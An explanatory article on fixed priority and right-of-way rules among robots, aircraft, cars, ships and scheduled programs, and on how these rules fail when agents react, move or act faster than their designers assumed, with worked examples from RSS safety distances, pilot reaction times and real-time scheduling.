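# Fixed priority rules among AI agents that act faster than the rules assumed

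## What is a fixed priority rule, and what does it assume about speed?

A priority rule determines which agent goes first when two want the same space, time or resource. Ships, aircraft and cars follow right-of-way rules. Programmers write priority rules into software as locks and queues, which keep two programs from changing the same file at the same time. "Agent" here means anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, from a crewed ship to a robot or an AI program with access to files and tools. Many priority rules are fixed, which means that the order is set before the agents meet and doesn't change during the encounter. The people who set the order assumed that the agents would have certain speeds and reactions, and AI agents can be much faster than they assumed.

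In January 2024 two delivery robots came face to face on a street in Cambridge, England, and stopped. *Co-op delivery robot has hilarious 'standoff' on streets* (Cutler, 2024) reports that a student paramedic who watched the standoff said it lasted "a few minutes". Starship Technologies, which owns the robots, responded that under its procedure for crossings, the robot on the traffic island reverses or moves aside, the robot already crossing advances, and then both go on their way.

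That procedure is a priority rule. The robot on the island is the give-way agent, which must move, slow or wait so that the other can pass. The robot on the crossing has priority and is the stand-on agent. "Stand-on" comes from the sea, where a vessel with priority must also hold its course and speed so that the other can predict its movement. The company did not explain why two robots with such a rule stood there for minutes. We can't tell from one bystander's account whether the rule failed or did not cover the spot where they met.

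Two robots that meet need a priority rule only if their plans conflict. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots at doorways, hallways and crossings, defines a conflict strictly. Two robots conflict if every pairing of the paths they would each prefer if alone puts them in the same place throughout some interval longer than a minimum δ. One of them then has to change its plan. If either robot has an equally good path that misses the other, there is no conflict. Two robots at a narrow doorway usually do conflict, and if they are identical, it is equally good for either to go first, so nothing in the situation determines which one should. A priority rule breaks this symmetry. According to the survey, if nothing breaks it, the robots may freeze or dodge back and forth.

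### Safe is one thing, getting through is another

Safety means that nothing bad happens; here, agents never collide or overwrite one another's work. Liveness means that every agent eventually gets to proceed. A rule can provide either one without the other, and a small experiment shows both cases.

*Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments* (Moraes, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) simulated two wheeled robots with arms in a space four metres square. Under its fixed rule, Robot 1 always had priority when the software predicted a conflict, and Robot 2 stopped or went to a waiting point. In a narrow aisle, robots with no coordination reached their goals in every trial, in about 14 seconds, but also produced a conflict in the shared zone every time. The fixed rule prevented these conflicts, but no robot reached its goal within the 55-second limit in any of the hundred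 trials. At a plain intersection, the same rule brought both robots through in every trial in 21 seconds, as fast as the more elaborate method the paper proposes. When an obstacle blocked the path, the rule failed every time, because having priority does not help a robot find another route.

These numbers should be read with some caution. The times within each hundred trials differ by hundredths of a second, so the hundred trials provide little more evidence than one would. The fixed rule was also included as a baseline to beat. Still, the results show that "no collisions" is a poor summary of how well a rule works.

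Liveness can fail in two ways. In a deadlock, each agent waits for another and none can proceed. *Well, isn't this the tiniest traffic jam you've ever seen?*, a page from the local radio station 92.9 NiN, describes a video of six delivery robots in Dallas that crossed paths on a sidewalk and froze, though the writer thought they seemed to have plenty of room to go around. In starvation, traffic keeps flowing but a low-priority agent waits indefinitely while others pass, like a driver on a side road who never finds a gap.

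One remedy is to let the agents or a controller recompute priority as the situation develops, for instance by waiting time or load. *Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning with Feasibility Guarantee and Deadlock Resolution* (2022) describes a version in which a badly stuck robot receives the highest priority and loses it once it has escaped and has no contact with the others. This gets robots moving, but before they meet, nobody can tell from the rule alone which will go first.

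### Why settle the order in advance?

The classic case for fixing rules in advance comes from Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995). *On social laws for artificial agent societies* considers a Stanford building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer could program all the robots, but would have to foresee every interaction and rewrite all the programs whenever a robot joined or left. The robots could instead resolve conflicts as they arise, but then a central arbiter may get more requests than it can handle, or the robots have to negotiate at every step. A convention such as "keep to the right of the path" prevents head-on collisions without a single programmer, an arbiter or constant negotiation. It rules out some plans, such as driving on the left, but lets each programmer count on what everyone else's robot will do.

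Agents may not need to exchange messages to apply a priority rule. *Multi-Robot Local Motion Planning Using Dynamic Optimization Fabrics* (2023) ranks two stuck robots by how close each is to its goal, and notes that no robot has to announce the result if all robots use the same ranking method and know each other's positions and goals.

A fixed priority rule also appeals because it makes blame easier to assign. If the robot on the island had rolled forward into the one on the crossing, an investigator would know where to start, although the law usually leaves the side with priority some duty as well. Priority based on what an agent claims about itself is less useful for this, because a claim is easier to fake than a position on a traffic island. The World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* describes hypothetical robots that broadcast their priority level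 and cargo to each other, and raises the question of what would stop a logistics company from programming its robots to exaggerate.

### Kinds of fixed rule

Fixed priority rules use different criteria, and some go by the type of agent. According to the World Economic Forum, robots on pavements currently give way to people by default, except when crossing a road as pedestrians do. Starship Technologies tells the public that its robot will reverse out of the way on a narrow pavement.

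Other rules assign priority by position. The island procedure does this, and so does the yield sign at a one-lane bridge, where drivers from one end wait for those from the other. "Give way to whoever comes from your right" is also a positional rule, but Shoham and Tennenholtz found that naive versions of it quickly produce deadlocks.

Drivers are less familiar with priority by identity number, but some cities have used it on smoggy days by letting cars with odd and even number plates drive on alternate dates. With two robots, the rule can be "Robot 1 always goes first." With more robots, each can have its own numbered time slot. Shoham and Tennenholtz reject that design for their building because most robots would be idle at any moment, and a trip that takes *t* steps alone would take on the order of *m* times *t* steps with *m* robots.

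Another fixed priority rule is order of arrival, as in a shop queue. *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014) builds on a scheme in which automated cars ask a program at the intersection for a slot of space and time. If two cars want the same slot, the one that sends its request first gets it. Order of arrival is fair in an obvious sense, but it makes everyone wait for the agent at the front. BBC News' *Cambridge delivery robots form orderly queue at traffic lights* reports that a cyclist saw seven delivery robots, then new to the city, lined up at a pedestrian crossing. By her account, they sat through three changes of the lights before one crossed.

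### What the rule takes for granted

"Any system of laws must assume certain capabilities," Shoham and Tennenholtz write, and their traffic laws for robots show how much the assumed capabilities can affect travel time. The robots live on a grid of *n* by *n* squares and normally move one square per unit of time. If they are blind, a law can still prevent collisions by making them all circulate, without stopping, along one fixed loop through every square, but a trip to a nearby square may then take on the order of *n*² steps. If each robot can see its immediate neighbours, a law that uses one-way lanes and gives priority by order of arrival at junctions also prevents collisions. On a large grid with few robots, reaching a goal *n* steps away under this second law takes about three times as long as it would for a robot alone.

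The designers' assumption about eyesight therefore determined which law they could write. Their assumption about speed is less visible. The snake is safe because all the robots move in single file at the same pace. If one robot doubled its pace, it would run into the robot ahead, even while making every turn the law requires. Design assumptions like these are the speeds, response times, action rates and numbers of agents for which someone wrote a rule or proved it safe. They are part of the rule even when its text leaves them out.

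Some priority rules state the traffic conditions they assume. The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US manual for road signs, advises yield signs only where traffic averages under 1,800 road users a day or 140 in the peak hour, along with several other conditions. It allows stop signs on all approaches where at least 300 road users an hour arrive on the major street and 200 on the minor one, for eight hours of a typical day. If the 85th-percentile speed on the major street (the speed that 85 percent of drivers stay at or below) exceeds 40 mph, 70 percent of those vehicle counts is enough. This lower threshold suggests that giving one street priority stops working well at lower traffic volumes when cars are faster.

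### The stop sign

The stop sign is designed around human drivers. Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars and Humans Face Inevitable Collisions* explains that it gives them a chance to look around without having to steer at the same time. The federal manual similarly lists, as one reason for a stop sign, a restricted view that "requires road users to stop in order to adequately observe conflicting traffic". Other reasons include a bad crash record and a minor road meeting a more important one. The manual advises considering a yield sign first where a full stop is not always necessary.

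An automated car can scan its whole surroundings in a fraction of a second, so the essay argues that it may not need to stop or even slow down to cross safely. This is right where human drivers are limited by their attention, but it is less convincing where a hedge blocks the view. A camera on the roof sees round a corner no better than a driver does, so the car still has to creep forward until it has a line of sight, however fast it processes what it sees.

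For now, automated cars are subject to the same stop sign rule as human drivers. The Federal Highway Administration counts driving automation systems among the operators its signs are meant for. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) models the stop sign as a required one-second halt, ranked above the minimum speed rule. After that second, the simulated car waits if another car is in the intersection and goes if the other car is still far away. Only this check for other cars is useful, and the computer could have made it while the car was still moving.

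If every car were automated, one could drop the pause. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes simulations by the computer scientists Dresner and Stone in which cars that reserved slots in an intersection had much shorter delays than cars at traffic lights. The result holds for balanced traffic with no human drivers. The cars still had priority by order of arrival, but without the waiting that human drivers need.

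### Four ways to outgrow a rule

An agent can be "faster" in several ways, each with a different effect on a rule. The stop sign example concerns an agent that reacts faster. Response time is the delay between the moment a conflict can be detected and the moment an agent begins to act on it. A rule that allows for a slow human response gives a quick agent more time than it needs, which, taken alone, makes things safer. The essay in Scientific American recalls that the psychologist James Gibson and the engineer Laurence Crooks defined safe driving in 1938 as keeping every potential hazard outside the distance the car needs to stop. If response time falls and speed stays the same, that distance shrinks. The benefit is not guaranteed. The same essay notes that automated cars can also respond excessively slowly when they need a human to step in.

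An agent that moves faster breaks the assumption about closing speed, the rate at which the distance between two agents shrinks. The rule may still require the right agent to give way but leave it too little time to do so. Cambridgeshire County Council says the delivery robots' programming limits them to 4 mph and that they average 3.7 mph, about walking pace. "Reverse or move aside" is a sensible instruction at that speed. On the grid, a robot that sees one square ahead but moves two squares before looking again can enter a square it never saw.

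The third way is to act more often, which breaks the assumption about action rate, the number of moves, requests or changes an agent makes per unit of time. If a crossing takes five seconds and a priority robot arrives once a minute, the give-way robot has 55 seconds in which to go. If the priority robot returns every five seconds, the give-way robot never gets to cross, even though neither robot has moved any faster and both have followed the rule at every encounter. Software agents also have a conflict window, which is the time between reading a shared state and acting on it. The more changes agents make per second, the more likely it is that another agent's change will fall within that window.

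Last, an agent may be much faster than the agents around it. The assumption that they are alike then fails, and neither side can predict the other. Faster reactions can then become a hazard. The essay in Scientific American observes that a car that rolls through a stop sign after a perfect scan will alarm the people nearby, because they assume that human rules still apply to it.

Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model assumes that agents "have the same hardware". They handled differences in speed in an extension to their traffic laws, which gives different speeds different lanes. If the robots' preferred speeds range from *v*₁ to *v*₂ and there are *s* kinds of lane, each robot can stay within (*v*₂ − *v*₁)/*s* of its preferred speed for all but a small part of its trip. With preferred speeds between one and five squares per time unit and four kinds of lane, the difference is at most one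 square per time unit. The proof assumes that robots can choose their speed, and it excludes the case where a robot cannot reach another's preferred speed, which is the position of a person walking beside a faster machine.

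## How much time does a right-of-way rule need to prevent a collision?

The give-way agent has to detect the other agent, decide what to do and complete its maneuver before the two meet. The time available for this is the detection range (the distance at which the give-way agent can first notice the other agent) divided by the closing speed.

Suppose two aircraft can see each other at 3 km. They have 30 seconds before they collide if they close at 100 m/s, but only 12 seconds if they fly head-on at 450 km/h each, which is a closing speed of 250 m/s.

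### What a pilot does in 12.5 seconds

*Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimates how much of this time a pilot uses up. A pilot takes 0.1 seconds to see an object, 1 second to recognize it as an aircraft, 5 to realize that it is on a collision course, 4 to decide whether to turn left or right, and 0.4 to move the controls. The aircraft then takes 2 seconds to respond, which brings the total to 12.5 seconds. At 100 m/s this leaves 17.5 seconds to spare, but at 250 m/s the aircraft meet half a second before the turn begins.

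After the 12.5-second reaction time, the aircraft has only started to turn and still has to get clear. A fairly ordinary banked turn, with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², takes nearly 8 seconds to shift its path by 150 metres. Reaction and turn together take about 20 seconds, so a range of 3 km is enough only up to a closing speed of about 150 m/s.

Every US pilot has a duty to see and avoid other aircraft, so the pilot with priority must act if the other one doesn't turn. Suppose both pilots see each other at the same moment, and the one with priority holds course and waits for the other to give way. Even if the other pilot does everything right, their aircraft won't visibly turn for 12.5 seconds. If it hasn't turned by then, the pilot with priority needs another 4 seconds to decide, 0.4 to move the controls and 2 for the aircraft to respond. The evasive maneuver therefore begins after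 18.9 seconds at the earliest, which is too late at any closing speed above about 160 m/s.

The evidence for the 12.5 seconds is weak. A note under the FAA's table cites the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A99P0168*, on a collision between two light aircraft at Cloverdale, British Columbia. According to the note, the Canadian report took the numbers from data on "typical" recognition and reaction times released by the US Naval Aviation Safety Center. The note doesn't give the number of pilots or the spread of their times. Nine of the 12.5 seconds are for judging the other aircraft's course and choosing a direction, the steps on which pilots probably differ most. The figure is good enough to show that 30 seconds is ample and 5 is far too short, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 12 seconds from 13.

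A pilot may also have less time to react because pilots do not always notice an aircraft as soon as it is close enough to see. The FAA warns that an aircraft on a collision course appears almost motionless, stays small for a long time and then suddenly fills the window. This happens because apparent size doubles each time the distance halves. At a closing speed of 250 m/s, starting from 3 km away, the first doubling takes 6 seconds and the fourth takes three quarters of a second. The eye can also focus only within a cone of about 10 to 15 degrees, and takes a second or two to refocus from the instrument panel to an aircraft a mile away.

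One remedy is to detect the other aircraft earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board, whose findings the FAA's circular cites, concluded that cockpit alerts based on broadcast aircraft positions would have given 30 to 39 seconds of warning before a 2019 collision near Ketchikan, Alaska. They would have given more than 20 seconds in most other recent midair collisions.

Reacting faster also helps. An automated pilot that recognizes the conflict and decides in half a second still needs 2 seconds for the aircraft to respond and nearly 8 for the turn to take effect, a little over 10 seconds in all. It would just avoid a collision at a closing speed of 250 m/s, where the human pilot would be too late. At 300 m/s, it would have only 10 seconds and would also be too late. Most of the time it needs is for the aircraft to respond and turn, which faster computing cannot shorten.

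### A following distance with a proof

Dividing range by closing speed gives the time to collision only if the closing speed stays the same. When one car follows another at equal speed, the closing speed is zero, so the division gives unlimited time, yet the rear car is in danger as soon as the front car brakes. The rear driver needs to know how fast the gap could start to shrink.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived a minimum gap from the worst case. They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, and they wanted a proof because road tests take too long. By their estimate, showing through driving alone that a car causes at most one fatality in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive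 Safety (RSS). For two cars in one lane, its formula in simplified notation is:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *d* is the smallest safe gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, *d* is zero.
- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time.
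- *a* is the most that the rear car may accelerate during its response time.
- *b* is the least that the rear car will brake afterwards.
- *B* is the most that the front car will brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, pessimistically assuming that it is still speeding up. The third is its braking distance from the resulting higher speed. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car also moves forward before it stops.

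Suppose one car is following another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car travels 21.5 metres before it brakes and 66.1 metres while braking, and the front car travels 25 metres, so the safe gap is 62.6 metres. If the rear car can accelerate at 6 m/s², it may reach 26 m/s before it brakes, and the safe gap is 82.5 metres. With the original acceleration limit and a response time of 0.1 seconds, the safe gap is 28.5 metres.

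A quick reaction therefore shortens the required gap by more than half, but it cannot shorten it much further. Even with a response time of zero, the rear car would need 25 metres, because it brakes half as hard as the front car. Speed matters more, since the gap needed with a one-second response time grows from 62.6 to 172.6 metres if both cars drive at 40 m/s instead of 20.

To turn the formula into a guarantee, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also specify what the rear car must do. When the gap falls below *d*, the car may accelerate at up to *a* for the response time. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it stops while the gap is still too small, it must not start. The proof is by induction. The gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide. When it first does, it is still just large enough for the worst case, so the rear car either regains a safe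 gap or stops without a collision. Both outcomes are as safe as the starting situation, so the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves the same-lane case in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions. A proof in such software guards against errors in the reasoning, but not against a real car braking less hard than the proof assumes because its brakes are worn.

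The guarantee covers only a front car that brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse. The rear car must react within *ρ*, keep its acceleration below *a*, brake at *b* or harder, and measure the gap and speeds correctly. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² rather than 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A rear car that has kept exactly the prescribed gap and behaves as badly as the model allows then needs 5 metres more than it has, and hits the stationary front car at about 6 m/s. The car with the 0.1-second response time is no better protected against a wrong value of *B* than the slower one, because it has used its faster reaction to drive closer.

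A very large *B* would be safer, but in the extreme case the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values so that every driver knows what it may assume about the others, and they suggest different values for robotic and human drivers, and for wet or icy roads.

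### Which limit did the other agent break?

An agent that breaks a speed limit voids a safety proof only if the proof used that limit. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (Pruekprasert and Nakadai, 2025) compared two spacing rules in a simulated urban air mobility (UAM) corridor, a reserved route for air taxis and drones over a city. Two to eight aircraft flew single file through 5 km of corridor at 60 to 80 m/s.

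Under the first rule, an aircraft brakes when the gap to the one ahead falls to a fixed distance. The researchers tried distances from 200 to 1,200 metres, plus 20 metres for reaction delay. Under the second rule, it brakes when the gap falls to the RSS distance, which changes with the speeds of both aircraft. Each rule also determines how long an aircraft must wait before following another into the corridor. The researchers ran every version a thousand times.

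While all aircraft kept to the speed limits, none collided under either rule. The researchers then simulated an intruder that forced the first aircraft to brake at 4 m/s² for ten seconds, which took it well below the minimum speed.

| Spacing | Collisions after the hard braking, two aircraft | Collisions after the hard braking, eight aircraft | Exit time of the last of eight aircraft in normal traffic |
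|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 200 m | 19.6% | 23.2% | 142 s |
| Fixed, 400 m | 0.1% | 21.0% | 156 s |
| Fixed, 800 m | 0% | 18.5% | 191 s |
| Fixed, 1,000 m | 0% | 0.8% | 212 s |
| Fixed, 1,200 m | 0% | 0% | 226 s |
| RSS | 0% | 0% | 191 s |

In normal traffic, the last of eight aircraft leaves the corridor 49 seconds later with RSS spacing than with a fixed separation of 200 metres, which is equally safe as long as nobody breaks the limits. But a fixed rule needs 1,200 metres to prevent collisions during the hard braking, and the last aircraft then takes another 35 seconds.

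The 800-metre rule and RSS have the same exit times in normal traffic but very different collision rates, so RSS's extra safety must come mostly from when the aircraft brake. If the first aircraft has slowed to 30 m/s and the next is still flying at 80, the RSS distance is about 1,117 metres, but under the fixed rule the follower doesn't brake until the gap is down to 820. If the follower is flying at 60 m/s behind an aircraft at 80, the RSS distance is zero. The fixed rule may still make the follower brake, which then creates a problem for the aircraft behind it. This could be why the 800-metre rule works for two aircraft and fails for eight.

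RSS still worked because its proof does not depend on the minimum speed. The proof does depend on the braking limit, which was 4 m/s² in these simulations, and the first aircraft braked at that rate. Nobody tested harder braking. When both aircraft fly at 70 m/s, the RSS distance is 347 metres, and a first aircraft braking at 6 m/s² would stop in 204 metres less than the formula assumes. The simulated aircraft were also points on a line that could slow to a standstill. An air taxi that can hover might do the same, but the proof does not apply to an aeroplane that has to keep flying, because it requires every aircraft to end up stationary.

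### Pursuers at 0.9 and 1.5 times the speed

In *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) simulated eight aircraft flying back and forth across a sphere 7.5 km wide while three pursuers tried to ram them. The eight aircraft cruised at 250 m/s and could reach 500 m/s, speeds that resemble those of fighter aircraft rather than small drones. The pursuers' top speed was either 0.9 or 1.5 times that of the aircraft they chased.

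The researchers compared two control barrier functions, automatic controllers that change the planned course as little as they can while trying to keep some measure of safety above a threshold. One used distance as its measure, and the other used how soon another aircraft could arrive if it came as aggressively as possible while the evader flew straight on. The second controller applies the time budget directly, without relying on the other aircraft's intentions.

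Against the slower pursuers, evaders had 5.10 collisions per 100 seconds without a controller, 0.24 with the distance-based controller and 0.10 with the time-based one. Against the faster pursuers, the figures were 6.69, 5.08 and 2.54. Measuring time instead of distance cut collisions by at least half in both cases, but the time-based controller still had 25 times as many collisions against the faster pursuers as against the slower ones. The evaders also reached only about half as many of their destinations.

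The time-based controller takes the pursuer's top speed as an input, so a lack of speed information does not explain its failure. A more likely explanation is that an evader can accelerate away from a slower pursuer, whereas a faster one can catch up again after a miss. Two speed ratios are too few to show where the change occurs. In a second experiment, with evaders flying in formation, the time-based controller had hardly any advantage against fast pursuers, with 4.67 collisions per 100 seconds versus 5.14.

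These numbers are probably too pessimistic for traffic in which some agents are merely fast, because most agents do not try to hit others. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues prove a safety result for their method, but the controller they tested estimates the time to collision with a neural network, which sometimes overestimates that time and sometimes underestimates it. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not apply to this controller.

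### Checking the assumptions during operation

An agent cannot know beforehand that others will stay within the assumed bounds, but it can watch them. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for ships and tested it in a laboratory pool, where a one-metre model tugboat had to avoid a 2.6-metre model drillship.

To find out how much a vessel's motion can vary, the researchers first sent a vessel across the pool with random commands in about 100 trials and recorded the forces that their model of its motion did not explain, such as those from waves. They took the most extreme values as bounds, simulated 1,500 journeys within them, and drew a region around all the positions, headings and speeds the vessel could reach in the next 2.5 seconds. They checked the regions with another 1,500 simulated journeys and concluded that at most about 4.5 percent of journeys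 would leave them.

During a trial, the tug measured what the drillship was doing and looked up the matching region. It then checked the conditions under which the rules of the sea call for an evasive maneuver. The other vessel must be ahead or to the right, pointing in a conflicting direction and closing fast enough to pose a risk, and all of this must hold from 1 to 2.5 seconds into the future. If the region allowed any such encounter, the tug turned about 46 degrees to the right. An ordinary monitor would predict a single path for the drillship and turn the tug only if that path led to an encounter.

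In head-on encounters with waves, the tug began to evade after 5.5 seconds on average with the region-based monitor and had no collisions in eight encounters. With the monitor that used a single predicted path, it began after 8.6 seconds on average and collided in three of eight. A third monitor, which used the time to the closest point of approach, reacted sooner on average but less consistently, and the tug collided in one of ten encounters. Dietrich and colleagues write that their region-based monitor consistently began evasion earlier than the single-path monitor, but in crossing encounters with waves it took 5.6 seconds against 5.5. The samples are also small, so the region-based monitor's record of no collisions in 40 encounters is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 7 percent.

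This monitor looks for encounters, and its predictions are only as accurate as the disturbance bounds from the first trials. After the experiment, the researchers compared those bounds with the measured disturbances and found that the disturbances had exceeded them in 2 of 60 trials with waves. The vessel may still have stayed within its predicted region in those two trials, because the regions allow for combinations of bad conditions that rarely occur together. But the comparison relied on a log of the vessel's control commands, which another ship would not normally have.

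An agent can check from outside how the other one moves. The tug could save the region it predicted for the drillship and check 2.5 seconds later whether the drillship is inside it. One miss would mean little if the regions allow for 4.5 percent, but repeated misses would show that the bounds do not fit this vessel. A following car could likewise measure how hard the car ahead brakes and compare that with *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes monitors of this general kind, derived from its formal model of RSS and used to test whether simulated cars match the model.

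The interval between rule checks also uses up some of the time available to prevent a collision. The tug's computer evaluated the rules 1.4 times per second on average, or about once every 0.7 seconds. At its intended speed of 0.1 m/s, the tug moved 7 centimetres between checks. Two aircraft with a closing speed of 250 m/s would come nearly 180 metres closer in the same time.

Once another agent has exceeded the assumed bounds, a careful agent can first use whatever capacity it has held in reserve. In the RSS example, 4 m/s² is the minimum braking assumed of the rear car, and its brakes may be capable of more. If the front car unexpectedly brakes at 10 m/s² and the quick rear car can brake at 8 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of less than 8 metres and has 28.5 metres. A car that needs its full braking power to achieve *b* has no such reserve.

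If there is no emergency yet, the agent can switch to more cautious assumptions. A rear car that now expects the front car to brake at 10 m/s² needs a gap of 67.6 metres at 20 m/s with a one-second response time. If it slows to 15 m/s while the front car continues at 20 m/s, it needs only 37 metres, and the gap grows. Dietrich and colleagues found in simulation that doubling the time horizon for collision risk from 10 to 20 seconds made the vessel evade after 4.0 seconds instead of 6.8. The longer horizon takes no extra computation, and a vessel can change the setting mid-mission.

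The agent should also stop counting on its priority. One of the principles behind RSS is that "right-of-way is given, not taken", and another requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another. These principles help an agent only if it learns early enough that the other will not give way. If two aircraft see each other at 3 km and close at 250 m/s, they have 12 seconds before they meet. A pilot who realizes after 6 seconds that the other will not give way has 6 seconds left, but by the FAA's figures it takes 6.4 seconds to decide on a turn, move the controls and wait for the aircraft to respond.

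## What happens when agents act more often than the rule allowed for?

In fixed-priority scheduling, engineers can calculate exactly how one agent's higher action rate affects the others. Several programs share one processor, and the highest-ranked program with work to do always runs. If a higher-ranked program makes a request while a lower-ranked one is running, the scheduler interrupts the lower one, which later resumes where it stopped.

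Liu and Layland's *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (1973) describes each task by its run time *C*, which is how long it needs the processor, and its period *T*, which is the interval between one request and the next. The task must finish each request before the next one arrives. Liu and Layland assumed constant intervals, but *T* can also be the minimum gap between requests, because a later request only leaves more time for lower-priority tasks.

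A task uses a share *C*/*T* of the processor. Liu and Layland proved that when tasks with shorter periods have higher priority, *m* tasks always meet their deadlines if their shares add up to no more than *m*(2^(1/*m*) − 1). This bound is 83 percent for two tasks and 78 percent for three, and it approaches 69 percent as the number of tasks grows. Above the bound, tasks may still meet their deadlines, depending on how their periods fit together. Liu and Layland also proved that if any fixed priority order meets every deadline, ranking tasks from shortest period to longest does too.

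### From 8 units to 20

The bound only tells an engineer that a set of tasks is safe. To find when a low-priority request finishes, one starts from the worst moment, which Liu and Layland showed is when all the higher-priority tasks make a request at the same instant. The response time *R*, here the whole time from request to completion, is then the smallest solution of:

*R* = *C* + Σ ⌈*R*/*Tⱼ*⌉ *Cⱼ*

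The sum covers every task *j* with higher priority, and the brackets mean "round up". The rounded value of *R*/*Tⱼ* is the number of requests task *j* makes before the low-priority task finishes, and each request takes *Cⱼ*. Since *R* appears on both sides, the calculation starts with *R* = *C* and is repeated until *R* stops changing.

Suppose a high-priority agent needs the processor for 2 units of time in every 5, and a low-priority agent needs it for 4 units within 10. Running alone, the low-priority agent would finish at 4. The high-priority agent makes one request in that time, which delays the finish to 6. It makes a second request before 6, which delays the finish to 8. No third request arrives before 8, so the low-priority agent finishes with 2 units to spare. Together the agents use 80 percent of the processor, which is within the bound.

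If the high-priority agent doubles its rate, running for 2 units in every 2.5, the same calculation goes through 4, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 18 before settling at 20. The low-priority agent misses its deadline by 10 units, even though the scheduler applied the priorities correctly. In *Fundamental Design Problems of Distributed Systems for the Hard-Real-Time Environment*, Mok (1983) notes more generally that a logically correct program may still malfunction if its timing assumptions do not hold.

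The two agents now need 120 percent of the processor, so no order could meet both agents' needs. The fixed order puts the whole shortfall on the low-priority agent, which needs 4 units of processor time in every 10 but gets only 2. Its delays therefore accumulate, and its second request takes 30 units to finish and its third takes 40.

| The high-priority agent needs 2 units in every | Combined demand | The low-priority agent's first request finishes at |
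|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 8 |
| 4 | 90% | 8 |
| 3.5 | 97% | 10 |
| 3 | 107% | 12 |
| 2.5 | 120% | 20 |
| 2.2 | 131% | 44 |
| 2 | 140% | never |

The first increase in the action rate, from one request every 5 units to one every 4, does not delay the low-priority agent at all, so someone watching only its finishing times would get no warning. Near the bottom of the table, a much smaller change turns a long delay into starvation.

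The model needs a minimum gap between requests because the problem can also occur when the average rate stays the same. If the high-priority agent issues four requests together and then no more until 20 units have passed, its average is still one request every 5 units. But the burst occupies the processor for 8 units, so the low-priority agent finishes at 12.

Fixed priority can also fail when there is enough capacity for everyone. Suppose the high-priority agent keeps to its original rate and the other needs its 4 units within 7. Combined demand is 97 percent, but the low-priority agent still finishes at 8, one unit late. A scheduler that always runs the request with the nearest deadline would let it finish at 6. The high-priority agent's second request would then wait for one unit and finish at 8, before its deadline at 10. Liu and Layland proved that changing priorities this way meets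 all deadlines as long as demand doesn't exceed 100 percent.

The formula for *R* includes only tasks with higher priority, so an agent's extra requests harm only the agents below it. For example, a low-priority agent can double its rate without delaying anyone above it. That is a reason to give unpredictable agents low priority, but it conflicts with Liu and Layland's order, which puts the agents with the most frequent requests at the top and is best only if the stated rates are accurate.

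### Waiting for a gap in traffic

Drivers on a minor road are in a similar position to the low-priority agent. Troutbeck and Brilon's *Unsignalized Intersection Theory* describes how traffic streams are ranked at junctions without traffic lights, with each stream yielding to all those above it. A waiting driver needs a gap in the higher-ranked traffic. The smallest gap drivers will accept is the critical gap, *t*_c. The follow-up time, *t*_f, is the extra time each further car in the queue needs to follow through the same gap.

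Suppose that cars on the major road pass at random, at an average of *q* per second. The fraction of gaps longer than *t* seconds is then e^(−*qt*). One waiting car can enter if the gap is at least *t*_c, a second if it is at least *t*_c + *t*_f, a third if it is at least *t*_c + 2*t*_f, and so on. Adding up these fractions and multiplying by the number of gaps gives the most cars per second that can leave the minor road:

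capacity = *q* e^(−*q t*_c) / (1 − e^(−*q t*_f))

*Analyzing Intersection Gap Acceptance Behavior with Naturalistic Driving Data* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Highway Capacity Manual, a standard American reference, gives a base critical gap of 6.5 seconds for a car going straight across a two-lane major road. With a follow-up time of 3.5 seconds, about 603 cars an hour can leave the minor road when 400 an hour pass on the major one. That capacity falls to about 200 when 1,200 cars an hour pass on the major road, and to about 35 at 2,400, because cars then pass every 1.5 seconds on average and only 1.3 percent of the gaps are long enough.

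The last of these figures is the least reliable. According to Troutbeck and Brilon, the assumption of random arrivals is poor at high flows because it implies many gaps of less than a second. Real cars bunch up, which can leave longer gaps between the bunches. The formula also treats all drivers as identical and perfectly consistent, but Troutbeck and Brilon put the resulting error at only a few percent.

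### Do drivers lose patience?

A driver who has waited a long time can go sooner by accepting a smaller gap. If everyone on the minor road accepted gaps of 4.5 seconds instead of 6.5, its capacity at the highest flow would rise from 35 to about 132 cars an hour. If long waits make drivers do this, the liveness problem also becomes a safety problem, because smaller gaps raise the risk of a collision.

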